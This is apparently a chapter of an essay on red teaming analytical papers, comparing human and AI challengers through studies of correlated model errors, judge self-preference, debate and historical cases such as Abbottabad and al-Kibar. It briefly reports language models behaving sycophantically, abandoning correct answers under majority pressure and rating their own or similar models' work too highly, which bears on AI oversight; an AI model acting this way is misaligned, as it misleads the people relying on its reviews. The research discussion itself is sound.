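Swapping the countries' names, or moving the crisis to another part of the world, tests whether the model responds to the situation or to what it has learned about particular countries. If the rival blockades the port less often under another country's name, the original result depended partly on the first country's reputation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used this kind of design, with leading commercial models acting as nations in simulated conflicts in different regions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites earlier work that found left-leaning political preferences in models, which can also affect what they treat as credible.

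An unusual run can be more useful than the total. In one of the 100 games, the rival leaves both channels open but stops every tanker for a two-day safety inspection. Nobody on the red team had thought of that. The team can add it to the table as a fourth hypothesis and check whether the coast guard has been hiring inspectors, though the run is not evidence that the rival plans to do it.

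## Who should do the challenging: people, other models or the same model

The model that wrote the blockade paper could also review it, as could another company's model, a colleague of the official who asked for the paper, or a retired naval officer who has never heard of it. These reviewers differ in price and speed, but the most important difference is how likely each is to share the author's mistakes.

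A challenger can be independent of the author in four ways: information, method, incentive and training. A challenger with independent information has evidence the author did not have. One with an independent method reaches an answer by another route, for instance from base rates instead of news reports. One with independent incentives gains nothing from the paper's success. For an AI system, that depends largely on who writes its instructions and who decides which of its objections to pass on. A challenger with independent training learned about the world from different material, which for a person is an education and a career, and for a model is the text and feedback its developers used.

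The ratings below are rough, and a good prompt or a bad appointment could change several of them.

| Challenger | Information | Method | Incentive | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, told to criticise its own paper | None | Little | Depends on who runs it | None |
| Same model, new conversation, given only the question | Some, if it searches again | Little | Depends on who runs it | None |
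| Another company's model, given only the question | Some, if it searches | Some | Depends on who runs it | Partial |
| Colleague of the official | Some | Some | Little | High |
| Outside specialist | High | High | Usually high | High |

Each kind of independence would catch different errors in the blockade paper. Its fuel figure was three years out of date. Another company's model might well repeat the figure, since developers train on much of the same public text, but anyone who looked up the current statistics would find the error. The official's loaded question would bias any model that received it, but even the same model did better with a neutral question. Someone who had worked offshore supplied the missing explanation, a drilling rig.

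### Cheap, tireless and unafraid

The Red Team Analysis Society, which sells access to an AI devil's advocate called Sphinx, argues that people can take criticism from software more calmly because "issues of power and domination are removed". The wider case is that AI challengers cost little, don't get tired and have no career to risk. These arguments are all partly true.

A model can produce objections quickly, but someone has to check them. If it produces forty in a minute and a specialist needs fifteen minutes for each, the review takes ten hours. Garvey and Svendsen (2024), in *Can Generative-AI (ChatGPT and Bard) Be Used as Red Team Avatars*, tried the two chatbots as red team members for developing scenarios and called the results "somewhat disappointing". Writing suitable prompts soon took more time than the answers were worth. That part of the finding is probably out of date, because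 current models need much less careful prompting than the chatbots of 2024 or earlier. Garvey and Svendsen also concluded that red teaming still needed properly verified human intelligence, and better prompting does not remove that need.

Models can review drafts at any hour, which is useful when a ministry wants every draft reviewed. But another review of the same draft helps only if it finds errors that the earlier ones missed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. When the same model answered a question twice, the errors in its two answers had a correlation of 0.91.

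Models have no careers to protect, but sycophancy can affect what they write in much the same way that fear affects what people write. Models also give way to majorities. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions with two possible answers. A copy that was alone in being right switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time, while a copy that was alone in being wrong switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels made up of different models, most clearly on those with seven members.

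An AI system can also voice an objection without removing the risk to the person who raised it. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran discussions in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, an AI system posted its own counterarguments, which improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI system an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. These results cover how people experienced the discussions, so they don't show whether the groups made better decisions.

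*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier experiment with junior members, found both relief and impatience in response to an AI devil's advocate. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought the group might as well save its energy if the decision would be the same anyway.

### How shared blind spots add up

Suppose an analysis office has made 1,000 errors, and three reviewers each miss 40% of them. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

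0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064,

so 64 errors survive. Now suppose that 300 of the errors lie in a blind spot common to all three, such as facts that changed after their training. All 300 survive. If each reviewer also misses 40% of the other 700, another 45 or so get through, and the total is about 345, more than a third.

That comparison is a little unfair, because each reviewer now misses 58% of all errors instead of 40%. Suppose instead that each still misses 40%, made up of the 300 shared errors and 100 of the other 700. All three then miss about two of those 700 on average, so 302 errors survive, nearly five times as many as with independent reviewers. Adding ten more reviewers with the same blind spot would still leave at least 300 errors, while adding a single reviewer without it, who also misses 40% of all errors, would leave about 121.

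Real blind spots have no sharp edges, so researchers usually measure the correlation between two reviewers' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

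both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as well as its written answers. With one type of classifier, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies those correlations to an author that accepts 40% of false claims.

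| Reviewing model | Accepts | Correlation with the author | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 40% | 0 | 16% |
| Different family | 40% | 0.26 | 22% |
| Same family | 40% | 0.36 | 25% |
| Same family, more accurate | 30% | 0.36 | 20% |

In this example, a more accurate reviewer from the same family is better than an equally weak one from a different family. The measured results are consistent with this, since using different families made little difference. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Buying the second model from a different company is sensible, but the model also needs to be accurate.

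Correlations between pairs of reviewers may also not show how many errors a larger group will miss. Suppose two teams each have three reviewers who each miss half of all errors, with no correlation between any two reviewers' misses. In the first team, every error gets past either exactly two reviewers or none, so the team catches them all. In the second, every error gets past either exactly one reviewer or all three, so the team misses a quarter of them.

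Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and tests 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The size of this gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar pattern in programming tasks.

A red team can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by running the opposites check on two models. If both models accept a claim and its opposite, they certainly share an error. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot catch cases in which both models accept the false claim and firmly reject the true one, which look the same as correct agreement.

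### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, but accurate models also made similar mistakes even when they had different makers and designs.

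Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This is a problem for anyone who wants the best available model to write the analysis and the next best to challenge it. A later experiment, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), gave seven models 64 invented market situations and looked at trades that did not help to correct a wrong price. The capability of a pair of models predicted how similar those trades were, but whether they had the same maker did not. With only seven models, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the maker.

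Larger panels do little to solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine model judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, less often than its best member, at 84.2%. Kohli's comparison figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared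 errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Using people's answers as the standard would also make the human annotators look better.

The small models in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did even worse by the same formula. Thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families.

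Forecasts seem to follow the pattern too, though the best-known number exaggerates it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, on 568 settled questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier work that Spiro cites. However, Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which inflates the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 40% and 60% to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1, although they never gave the same answer. The models' shared bias is better evidence, since all three forecast "yes" too often, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their answers cannot remove an error that they all make in the same direction.

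These results are a stronger argument against letting models vote than against using several of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a red team can keep it, because it only needs someone to raise the objection and someone else to check it against the statute.

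Using more models also produces more false alarms. If each of 15 models independently objected to 5% of sound claims, 54% of sound claims would draw at least one objection. Three or four models are probably enough for most papers, with a person to read their objections.

The newest model is not always the best challenger. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared 28 models' forecasts over different horizons. The more capable models did better at short range but worse at long range, because they extended trends further and the trends sometimes broke. A simple base rate might therefore be a better check on a ten-year forecast of steadily growing trade than a more capable model.

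### Models reviewing their own work

Another problem with having a model review its own work is self-preference, the tendency to rate its own output too highly. This can extend to the output of similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across all nine judges, marks were higher for models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

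The strength of the bias varies by model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found it in every judge, but it was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. According to research cited in *Three Ceilings* (2026), self-preference persists even with objective marking rules, and using several judges reduces it but doesn't remove it.

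Some apparent self-preference may come from a model's inability to judge the answers. A model that could not solve a problem will also struggle to tell a good solution from a bad one, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judging model's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge rated the other model's answer just as highly, favouritism could not explain its rating of its own.

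About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance under this test. On a reading exam, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers more often. Gemma 2 9B did show a real bias toward its own answers on a test of helpfulness. It chose its own inferior answers 44% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it chose comparable answers by other models.

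Whether a model favours its own work or lacks the knowledge to spot its mistakes, it approves them, so the model that wrote the blockade paper should not have the final say on it. Another company's model would avoid the favouritism, but it would not help if it lacked the same knowledge. In that case, an outside source or a specialist might help.

### Devil's advocates that follow instructions

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this role to GPT-3.5, now several generations old. A separate AI system advised groups of people who were predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. That system was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% for Black defendants with few earlier offences, because the researchers had left such defendants out of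 its training data.

Some devil's advocates argued against the AI system's advice and others against the group's majority. Some only asked questions at the start, while others joined in the discussion. The version that challenged the AI advice and replied to people's arguments significantly improved the groups' judgment of when to rely on that advice, though mainly in the kinds of case the system had seen in training. Challenging the majority had no significant effect. This favours challenging the AI-supported analysis rather than the majority view. The groups with the most successful version performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so relying on satisfaction surveys could lead a ministry to abolish an effective red team.

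*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a newer model and more striking results. In it, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person knew some facts that the others did not, and a group could find the right candidate only by pooling them. Without help, all three members agreed on the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With help from GPT-5, which had no access to the right answer, 26 of 46 groups did so (56.5%), both when it messaged the whole group and when it messaged each person privately.

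The shared helper played devil's advocate, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these three tasks. Groups with the helper revealed more private facts about the right candidate, which suggests that much of the benefit came from getting people to say what they already knew. An outside red team that works from the finished paper would miss that benefit unless it also interviewed the people involved.

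Older research on human devil's advocates gives a reason to doubt that an assigned critic is enough. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 paper by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared assigned with sincere dissent. As Chiang and colleagues summarise this research, dissent is most powerful when the dissenters believe what they are saying, which is hard to reproduce through role-playing. Assigned advocates may also argue less persuasively and worry about their place in the group.

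Chiang and colleagues hoped that language models could get round this by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints" without social consequences for anyone. A model does remove those consequences. It is harder to say whether its viewpoint is genuine, but we can ask whether its objection is evidence of a flaw without knowing what the model believes. When a colleague objects without being asked, the objection is evidence because the colleague could have agreed. A model told to object will do so as readily to a sound paper as to a bad one, so the fact that it objects is not evidence of a flaw.

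The fact that it objects therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the sycophantic adviser's prediction of a collapse, and should not change anyone's estimate. The content of the objection can be useful, but only after someone has checked it.

A model can therefore do more than play a role if it is free to agree with the paper. The red team should give it only the question and record its answer before telling it to attack anything. If it predicts no blockade on its own, that disagreement is some evidence against the paper's forecast, within the limits of correlated error. The team can then tell it to make the strongest case against the paper and treat the result as a list of things to check.

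### Persuasive objections that are wrong

An AI critic can find a real fault in one paragraph and invent one in the next, and describe both well. Experiments with human judges show how much damage a false objection can do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In one condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen side.

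When the adviser disagreed with people who were wrong, 75% switched to the right answer, but when it disagreed with people who were right, only 49% kept their answer. A critic that is this persuasive and always objects will lower accuracy unless more than about 40% of the original judgments are wrong. In the sessions where the adviser disagreed, about 37% of the original judgments were wrong, and accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

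People judged more accurately when they heard both sides. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite positions over three rounds, and a human judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with this format, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a session with one adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

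Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. A ministry should probably not leave the final ruling on a debate to a model.

These experiments are a good reason to send the reader a reply with each objection, written by the paper's author or by another model told to defend the paper. But the experiments used questions with two possible answers, one known to be right. In a debate over the blockade paper, one side would argue for a blockade and the other, perhaps, for an exercise. The drilling rig might never come up, particularly if both debaters were copies of a model that had missed it. People were also still wrong after debate about 30% of the time in the COVID-19 study and 42% in the later one.

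### Mixed teams

The case for putting people and models on the same red team is that they probably make different mistakes. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) reports that, in one set of software projects, the errors of three statistical models had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another, but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the errors of the original human estimates. Those models were formulas fitted to the same data, so this is weak evidence about language models, which learn from human writing and may share more human errors. Spiro found some sign of this across five subject areas, where the models' biases resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT, though five areas are too few to establish much.

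The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* proposes a permanent mixed team to test American technology policy and export controls before they take effect. AI systems would search supply chains and generate ways around a proposed rule, and people would judge the diplomatic consequences and look for what the systems missed. The proposal asserts that a mixed team could have predicted China's restrictions on gallium and germanium exports, which followed American controls on semiconductors. That is plausible, but the claim is made in hindsight, and the proposal includes no trial.

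There are few direct tests, and their results are less encouraging. Carro and colleagues had one person discuss a question with two models, each arguing for a different one of the two possible answers. Accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after the person read it and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant. Discussion among people didn't help either. Accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. The largest gain came from combining people's separate answers after a debate and giving more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

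Members of a mixed team should therefore work separately at first. Chiang and colleagues cite their earlier finding that groups over-rely on AI advice even more than individuals do. If the naval officer reads the models' objections before forming a view, the team loses much of the benefit of inviting the officer.

For the blockade paper, models could open every citation, rerun the question in neutral wording and draft a long list of explanations for the ships. Meanwhile, two or three outsiders with different careers would write their own short lists. Someone who does not report to the official would compare the lists, check the objections that affect a key judgment, and pass on the ones that hold up, together with the author's reply.

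If a key judgment rests on a claim that every model accepts, a person should still open the source. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Claims on which the models disagree also need attention, but the disagreement is already a warning.

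## What a red team can and cannot catch

An analysis can come through red teaming with its key judgments intact and still be unsound, though readers may assume otherwise. Survival is still some evidence of soundness, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much.

### From "it survived" to "it is sound"

The conclusion needs four premises:

- The team examined everything the judgment depends on.
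- It would have noticed any flaw.
- It would have reported every flaw it noticed.
- A judgment in which nobody can find a flaw is true.

Red teaming can prove that an analysis has a weakness, but it cannot guarantee that there are none. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about red teaming AI models, and it applies to analyses too. One invented report was enough to show that the paper predicting a port blockade had a flaw, but its reasoning could still have been bad if all its sources had been genuine. CSET also calls the results of red teaming a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. A team that reviewed Monday's draft has not examined the sentence an official added on Tuesday, or the new answer a model gives after an update.

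A red team may miss a flaw because it lacks time or skills, or because it shares the author's blind spots. It may also fail to report a flaw it noticed, partly because of whom it works for. Even a team that notices and reports every flaw in the argument cannot guarantee that the conclusion is true, because a good argument from incomplete evidence can lead to a false conclusion.

### Hit rates and false alarms

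How much a reader can learn from a red team depends on two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong judgments the team objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound judgments it objects to. Suppose that 200 of an office's 1,000 key judgments are wrong, and its red team has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 25%. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general.

| | Wrong judgments | Sound judgments | Chance that the judgment is wrong |
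|---|---|---|---|
| The team objects | 120 | 200 | 37.5% |
| The team does not object | 80 | 600 | 11.8% |

If the red team objects to a judgment, the chance that the judgment is wrong rises from 20% to 37.5%, but most judgments that draw an objection are still sound. The chance of error falls to about 12% if the red team raises no objection, so a ministry that treats silence as clearance will still act on a wrong judgment about one time in eight.

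The risk is higher for a whole paper than for a single judgment. If a paper has four key judgments with independent errors and the team objects to none of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.882⁴, or about 39%. A lack of objections is also weaker evidence when the author is careless. If half of a model's judgments are wrong, about 35% of those that pass the same review are still wrong.

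False alarms make both answers less useful. The next table keeps the hit rate at 60% and changes only the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the team objects to sound and wrong judgments equally often, so the ministry learns nothing from it.

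A quota of objections produces false alarms. Suppose the ministry expects objections to half of the 1,000 judgments. The team has 320 objections it believes in, so it objects to another 180 judgments at random. About 21 of those will be wrong and 159 sound. The share of wrong judgments among those the team objects to falls from 37.5% to 28%, while the share among the rest stays at about 12%. A prompt that asks a model to "list ten problems with this paper" also sets a quota. The prompt should let the model answer that it found none.

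A limit on objections makes the lack of an objection weaker evidence that a judgment is right. If the team may raise only 100 of its 320 objections and chooses them at random, each objection is as likely to be right as before. But about 162 wrong judgments now go unchallenged, and the chance that an unchallenged judgment is wrong rises to 18%. A team with a limit should therefore list the objections it left out.

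An average hit rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose half of the 200 wrong judgments contain a kind of error that the team catches 90% of the time, and the other half contain a kind that it catches 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but 70 of the 80 missed errors are of the second kind. Reviewed analyses therefore contain fewer errors, but another review of the same kind would also miss most of those that remain.

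### Which errors a reviewer can see

An error is easier to find if it leaves a trace in the paper or in the record of how the model produced it. The ratings below are rough judgments, since the share of errors a red team catches would vary with the team and the paper.

| Error | Chance that a red team finds it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A source nobody can trace | High | Opening every source |
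| Probabilities that contradict each other | High | Consistency checks |
| A hidden assumption | Fairly high | Mapping the argument |
| A missing hypothesis | Varies with who is on the team | Answering the question without seeing the draft |
| Evidence nobody has collected | Low | Collecting it |
| A deception that fooled everyone | Low | A source the deceiver does not control |
| A fact nobody knows yet | None | Time |
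| Slightly wrong probabilities across many forecasts | None from a single paper | Hundreds of settled forecasts |

A red team usually can't collect missing evidence, but it can point out the gap and tell the reader how much it matters. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, recommend that analysts give a single probability and, separately, an assessment of how far new information might move it, which they call "responsiveness". The ceasefire forecast of 35% is highly responsive, because it should move to about 60% or 10% once the ministry learns whether peace talks have opened. The decision should probably wait until then if it can.

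Deception is difficult for a red team to catch because a good forgery is written to agree with the rest of the file, so even ten reviewers will find it consistent with the other documents. A red team also cannot discover facts that do not exist yet. If a leader has not decided whether to attack, there is no decision to discover, and the best available answer is a probability.

Slight miscalibration can go unnoticed across a large number of reasonable papers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 70% when the right figure is 65%. No reviewer could show from a single paper that the figure is five points too high. Even with a record of outcomes, it takes roughly 350 settled forecasts before a five-point gap is twice the typical random error. The error adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score per forecast, so a ministry making one decision can ignore it, but an office that issues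 thousands of forecasts should track them against outcomes.

### Was bin Laden in the compound?

In 2010, the CIA traced a man it believed to be a courier for Osama bin Laden to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The people living there burned their rubbish and had no telephone or internet connection. Analysts regularly saw a tall, bearded man walking behind the walls but could not identify him. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that much of the evidence would also have fitted another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

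By the final decision, the case had already been through a great deal of challenge. According to Time's *How It Went Down*, about 40 intelligence reviews between August 2010 and April 2011 examined competing explanations, especially that the man was not bin Laden. These reviews did not produce agreement. In March 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was there:

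| Source of the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| The leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden | 95% |
| Most of those present | About 80% |
| Michael Morell of the CIA | 60% |
| The lowest estimates | 30–40% |

On 25 April, a hand-picked group of analysts began a final red team exercise. *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear* (Hickok, 2014) describes how they spent 48 hours developing three alternatives to the view that bin Laden was living in the compound. He might be connected to the compound but not living there at the time, a different al-Qaeda leader might be living there, or the courier might have left al-Qaeda long before and be working for an unknown criminal. The analysts found the first alternative the most convincing, and their estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from 40% to 60%.

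Accounts differ on who ordered the review. Hickok says the CIA did. William McRaven, the admiral who planned and commanded the raid, recalls in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* (2021) that Obama asked Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, to conduct it. When Leiter reported a range that went as low as 40%, McRaven assumed the mission was off. Obama called the odds fifty-fifty and approved the raid anyway. On 1 May, US forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

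The red team contributed no new evidence and was useful mainly for showing where the doubt lay. Its preferred explanation accepted that bin Laden was linked to the compound and questioned only whether he was living there. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the team doubted this mainly because it did not believe he would risk having so many visitors. That assumption about his character turned out to be wrong.

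Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have given the red team's estimate less weight. They treat the lowest figure as the work of a red team whose job was to argue against the evidence, so that its estimate was slanted from the start. They also suggest that the 95% figure may have been too high, because the person who gave it had been leading the search. The average depends on how much weight each estimate gets:

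| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| All four estimates (40%, 60%, 80%, 95%), equal weight | 69% |
| The 40% estimate at half weight | 73% |
| Without the 40% estimate | 78% |
| Without the 40% and 95% estimates | 70% |

All of these are well above the president's 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that people tend to fall back on fifty-fifty in complicated situations, and cite research in which intelligence estimates of 50% were especially inaccurate.

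Whether to discount the red team's estimates depends on its instructions, and the evidence on those is mixed. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that it had orders to interpret the information sceptically. McRaven remembers its task as a review of the CIA's intelligence, and the Associated Press described it as a fresh look at the evidence. Some members of the April team gave estimates as high as 60%, which suggests they were giving their own views rather than arguing one side. The lowest figures may not have come from that team, because Hickok also reports estimates of 30% to 40% at a meeting on 29 March, almost four weeks before it started work. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a senior Pentagon official later told film-makers that the biggest doubter was nicknamed "Mr. Forty Percent".

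A red team should state whether its probability is its honest estimate or the strongest case it could make. Even an honest estimate shouldn't be averaged with the original forecast if the red team has evidence of its own. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, and the other learns of large air exercises and raises it to 40%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of about 84%, far above either analyst's estimate.

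The raid's success is weak evidence about the quality of the review. Because bin Laden was there, the CIA team leader's 95% has a Brier score of 0.0025 and the sceptic's 40% has a score of 0.36. But his presence was only about 2.4 times (0.95/0.40) as likely on the team leader's estimate as on the sceptic's. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible beforehand should now give about 70% to the team leader's. His absence would have been 12 times (0.60/0.05) as likely on the sceptic's estimate as on the team leader's.

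The decision could also be right even if the probability was wrong. McRaven planned the raid the same way whether or not bin Laden was there, and Obama later said that even a 50% chance was worth taking. So the outcome cannot show whether the red team improved or harmed the decision.

### Was Syria building a reactor?

In April 2007, Israeli officials showed American officials dozens of photographs of a large building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. The building looked like North Korea's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, and Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. A CIA-led task force agreed that it was a reactor. But after the mistake over Iraq's weapons, Bush's officials wanted more certainty.

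Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how the intelligence agencies used two red teams that had not previously seen the material. One team, a private analyst with a top-secret clearance, had to prove that the building was a reactor. The analyst received the photographs without being told where the building was, and within a few days identified it as a North Korean reactor. CIA director Michael Hayden told the other team, a group of the agency's senior weapons analysts, to prove that the building was something else.

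The red team spent a week looking for an explanation other than a real reactor. They considered a chemical weapons plant, a missile site and a vanity project of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, but none of these could explain the photographs of the interior. According to Hayden, the alternative with by far the most evidence was a fake reactor, perhaps one that Assad wanted someone to bomb.

Each team had orders to reach a particular answer, so its verdict was weak evidence by itself. The CIA analysts' failure to find a good alternative was more informative. If the building had been a missile factory, experienced weapons analysts with a week and all the available data would probably have found a good case for one. Suppose they would have failed to find a good alternative 80% of the time if the building was a reactor, and only 20% of the time if it was something else. Their failure then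 has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of a reactor. An official who had been 80% confident that it was a reactor should have become about 94% confident.

This works only if readers can tell when the team has failed to find a plausible alternative, as they could when the CIA analysts' best alternative was a fake reactor. A language model given the same instructions might instead write three fluent pages arguing for a missile factory.

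The fake reactor also shows why deception is hard to rule out. A perfect imitation would look like a real reactor in every photograph, so re-examining the photographs could not settle the question. Most of them came from a government that wanted the United States to attack. Other sources offered better protection against deception. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) quotes a 2008 speech in which Hayden said that the agencies had already marked the building as suspicious from their own images, and that pipes for a huge cooling system had appeared between it and the Euphrates. He added that analysts had tested whether North Korea was building the reactor for its own use.

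The red teams left officials more confident that the building was a reactor, but neither found a plant for separating plutonium from its fuel or any work on a bomb. Hayden therefore told Bush he had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Bush told Israel he could not justify an attack unless his agencies said it was a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

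Hayden (2011) writes that he told Bush that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, because he could conceive of no other use for it. The "low confidence" attached to that judgement referred to the missing evidence, but a reader could easily have taken it for a low probability, which is why Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state confidence and probability separately. The red teams did what they could about the gap in collection by showing officials exactly which evidence was missing.

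Some of the missing evidence was found only after 19 years. In August 2026, after Assad's fall, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited the area and a second site that the Syrian authorities had identified. The agency concluded that Syria had been building a reactor, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that the inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the agency's head said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons. Fuel rods do not prove that Syria also had a plutonium plant or a bomb design, so the findings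 fill only part of the gap that the red teams reported.

The case also produced a false alarm. Porter (2017) interviewed Yousry Abushady, a nuclear engineer with 23 years at the IAEA, for *Israel's Ploy*. After studying the CIA's video of the site frame by frame, Abushady was certain that a reactor there was implausible for several technical reasons. Few people were better qualified to object, but the IAEA's findings contradict him.

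The red teams on Al-Kibar mostly added confidence to a correct finding that the task force and the Israelis had already reached. The team that tried hardest to refute the finding could not, which seems to make Al-Kibar the stronger example in favor of red teaming, but much of the evidence about how well the teams worked comes from the officials who used them. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs Arms Control Wonk, wrote that he was "inherently suspicious" of accounts so full of the agency's good judgment. Officials are more likely to describe a review that came before a success than one that approved a mistake, so even twenty such accounts would not show how often red teams succeed.

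### How to measure a red team

The most direct test of a red team is to plant errors in papers whose facts are well established. An examiner might insert an invented source, an out-of-date figure or a probability that contradicts another. The red team then reviews the papers without knowing how many errors there are or where. Its hit rate is the share of planted errors it finds, and its false alarm rate is the share of untouched judgments it objects to.

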